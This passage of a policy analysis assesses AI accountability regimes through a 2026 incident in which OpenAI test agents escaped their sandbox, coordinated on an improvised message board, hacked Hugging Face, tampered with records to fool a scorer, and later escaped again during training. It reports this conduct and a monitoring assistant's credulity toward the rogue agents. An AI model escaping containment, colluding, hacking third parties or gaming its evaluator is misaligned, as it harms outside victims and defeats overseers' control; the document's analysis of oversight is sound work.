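The commitments are not legally binding, though Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish audit results.

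On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX among the companies at the meeting in place of xAI. The deadlines leave important choices to the companies:

| Deadline | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
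| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Which auditor to hire and how much access to give it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How ambitious the plan is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | What the committee does about a bad report |

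A company could meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Once the auditor started work, it might well discover the missing weapons test and tell the board, but the public would hear about it only if the company or the auditor's contract allowed it.

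The government might eventually do some checking too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump has set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that should report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, said officials were not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published documents that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

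Public promises can still have legal effects. If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive. The accord also leaves open turning its four layers into law. Until then, a company that quietly breaks its promise risks little except its reputation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has brought the most forceful case so far over how a company develops and tests its models. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The suit makes two claims, under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state has not announced any penalty under SB 53.

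Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

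The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

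80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger. Even then, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

The case shows how much verification depends on the power to demand evidence. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general, not from a public report under SB 53. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the accusation is true, even a subpoena is a slow way to learn what happened inside a company.

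### Should companies write their own safety rules?

The best argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that AI changes faster than legislation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. A law written in 2023 might have specified filters for a chatbot's answers and overlooked agents that break into other companies' computers. A developer can update its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger, and legislators can compare several companies' frameworks before deciding what to require of everyone.

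SB 53's weakness is that a company can comply by promising very little, and the threat of fines gives it a reason to. When the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This is a reasonable way to manage legal risk, but it means the law does not necessarily bind a company to its most ambitious commitments.

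A state standard would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, and it need not dictate their methods. The state could require every developer to show an independent tester that its model does not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and let the developer choose between better filters and different training data. National Law Review similarly argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model.

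Deciding what counts as "substantially" is difficult. A legislature that set a numerical threshold today could easily choose a bad one, because the science of measurement is so unsettled.

Even without better measurements, a state already knows enough to require developers to keep complete test records, monitor models during training and protect the weights from theft. For less well understood dangers, such as a model that hides its aims, it makes sense to let companies propose their own tests as a temporary arrangement, provided that legislators replace the weak ones as evidence accumulates.

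Neither approach works without verification. If California had required the weapons test by law, the developer could still have skipped it and claimed to have run it. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future rules, but reports from companies with something to hide are unreliable unless someone checks them.

### What each regime requires and verifies

The table separates each requirement from the checks on it. New York's column entries apply from January 2027.

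| Dimension | California and New York | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Required; no routine check of whether reports are true | Required, partly in confidence; the AI Office can check and has begun asking questions | Publication not required |
| Liability | Fines available; none announced | Fines available; none announced | No penalties |
| Controllability | No general power to halt a model | The Commission can demand changes or restrict a model; no known use of this power | No outside authority; the board committee oversees fixes |
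| Responsibility | Required, including compliance with the company's own framework; no routine check | Required; the AI Office can inspect documents and test models | Promised; an outside auditor checks the controls, but the results may stay private |
| Responsiveness | Little beyond a way to contact the developer; no check on its replies | Developers of the most advanced models must reduce serious risks, but the public complaints tool excludes this duty | No duty to consult or compensate affected people |

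## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident judged on all five dimensions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach led to California's lawsuit. It is also a good test of the five dimensions because outsiders can compare OpenAI's account with those of Hugging Face, an outside team and California.

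OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. The agents were not instructed to attack a real company, but many of their tasks may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

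OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. |
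| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

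OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The signal on 5 July is the hardest to excuse, because responders had evidence of a serious compromise and not just unusual traffic. Before it resumed testing, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but its incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents were working together, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

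### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

- **Time:** six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
- **Questions:** seven, on the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
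- **Dates:** 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work.
- **Money:** no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- **Exclusions:** the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its investigation and planned fixes.

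The team still found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Outside investigators are useful partly because they can reach a different conclusion from the same records.

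METR also checked whether it had the relevant records by drawing a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching its transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR achieved this coverage only because OpenAI kept supplying data. The plan had been for a single two-day visit, and on the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team eventually had about 1,300.

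Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In a New York Times story that The Indian Express republished, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. METR could not rule out that its AI assistants had deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific case of this.

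### Were the terms acceptable?

METR defends the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, let them question nine researchers, and gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

But METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. The admission is honest, but readers cannot tell which passages the worry softened.

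Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that if investigators can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite trade secrets, they can get it at AI companies too. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

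Calvin's criticism matters most for accountability. METR established what the agents did, but its terms kept it from judging what managers knew, whether they should have stopped the tests, and whether their remedies would work. Judged by assurance levels, METR's access was unusually deep but covered a narrow range of evidence. Its defenders can fairly reply that no law required OpenAI to let anyone in, so the alternative might have been no outside investigation. That is a good reason for investigators to accept such invitations and for legislators to make these investigations compulsory.

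### Why California's law did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California office that receives incident reports told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local. No one has reported a death, an injury or damage close to the law's $1 billion threshold. The only trigger that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception.

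KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That is debatable because the test measured hacking, not deception, and some of the earlier misconduct happened in training. But METR found that agents that tampered with their records did so to fool the scorer, not people, and the law also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These points make Snow's reading defensible, so the gap is more a fault in the law than in its enforcement.

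On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two proposals. The first would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models cannot get around internal controls.

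These changes would address the failure that allowed the breach, but the quoted wording does not lower the threshold for reporting. A company could detect an identical attack and still have no duty to tell the state. The definition of a serious incident also excludes attacks on the developer's own systems, such as the one METR could not examine.

Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 when it warned Governor Newsom that young companies often cannot afford to comply. The risk to smaller competitors would be lower if the new duties covered only developers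 above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Nobody can test that claim, but the bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have examined OpenAI's monitoring before the breach.

### Transparency: prompt, but incomplete

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack within about a day of finding the evidence. It then described the incident at a security conference and published its report, which included the warnings it had missed. OpenAI deserves credit for this, although it might not have been able to stay silent for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

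The report also omitted the agents' exact instructions and the sample messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the conference, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but that reason does not obviously apply to the instructions.

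A larger omission concerns other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, but had told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public knew about roughly a third of them at most:

27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge how many were trivial without descriptions of them. Voluntary disclosure and METR's investigation supplied most of the detail about the July breach, and the state's investigation supplied the larger total, but no mandatory incident report contributed to either.

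### Liability: many investigations, no judgment yet

Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August under the state's consumer protection laws, and California sent one around the start of October. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that attorneys general from 15 states were also seeking information, alongside the Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation of AI companies.

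Only California seems to have sued over the breach, and no judge had ruled on its claims by early December. In the suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI's own conduct helps his argument. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had published some of those signs itself, so the case is an example of the conflict between candour and avoiding liability.

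Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. The breach evidently did not destroy the company, which agreed in September to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion, but the attack may still have lowered the price.

The known consequences for OpenAI are mostly internal. It stopped all work on the research model on 25 July and later said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It gave no figure that outsiders could check, and there is no public evidence that many customers left. The penalties California wants could be small, perhaps as little as $400,000, which is about the value of the computing OpenAI gave METR for six days' work.

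Almost all of this evidence comes from court filings and news reports. An audit could have estimated OpenAI's internal costs, but METR's questions did not cover them.

### Controllability: requests without orders

On 4 August a group of states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to "cease and desist" from the testing that had led to the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI's response can't show whether outsiders could have made it stop, because it had already disabled the hacking test on 20 July. The letter was also a demand, not a court order. Members of Congress asked for key records and, according to Mission Local, got little.

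OpenAI could stop its own work once it decided to. It blocked the test across the company, shut down the research model and later paused some work on Astra, its next model. These steps are evidence that management has power over the research teams, but they don't show whether outsiders have power over management. OpenAI says its remedies went through its usual safety governance, including the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, but outsiders do not know whether the committee demanded anything that management did not already want.

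The injunction California wants would be a real test, especially if OpenAI considered the changes it required costly and mistaken. So far, the evidence comes from letters, press reports and OpenAI's own account, with nothing from audits or mandatory reports.

### Responsibility: which rules applied?

If the state's reading of SB 53 is right, OpenAI did not break the law's reporting rule by not filing a report. Whether it broke other laws is for the courts to decide. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, it would probably have been a crime. But US hacking law generally punishes intentional access, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended.

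Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The two published reports are not enough to determine whether it did, because OpenAI wrote one and METR had agreed not to examine the company's response. OpenAI has since promised fixed triggers for escalating an incident and clearer rules on who can pause a test. This suggests that staff on call in June had no clear rule to follow. If so, arguing that nobody broke a rule would be a poor defence.

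The new rules are easier to check. In its August report, OpenAI said the most severe alerts would page staff at any hour, and staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. California alleges that on 20 September, 25 days after the report, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

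If the allegation is true and the alert was severe enough to page staff, OpenAI probably failed to meet its own standard in under a month. An auditor could find out by comparing the times of the alert and the pause. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. An auditor could test that claim by running the monitors on the July records.

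### Responsiveness: fast for the victim, slower for everyone else

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and worked with the maker of the affected software to repair the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Hugging Face needed this help less because it had already detected and stopped the intrusion. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face found the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any compensation for Hugging Face or the datasets' owners.

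How quickly OpenAI responded depends on the starting date. It began containing the agents on 20 July:

- from the alert on 19 July: 1 day
- from the alert on 27 June: 23 days
- from the observations around 26 May: about 55 days

The first figure makes OpenAI look best, but Hugging Face and its customers needed OpenAI to act on the earlier signs. Outsiders can calculate the other two figures only because OpenAI disclosed those dates.

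The public's demands were broader. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois safety laws called for AI companies to negotiate a pact with each other on the pace of development and have outsiders verify it. The White House accord that OpenAI signed later that month covers controls and audits but not pace. OpenAI did slow some training while it assessed its safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, but it made that decision alone and could reverse it without anyone else's agreement.

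Most of the evidence on responsiveness comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents had read people's data, but neither METR's seven questions nor SB 53 required anyone to ask those people what they needed.
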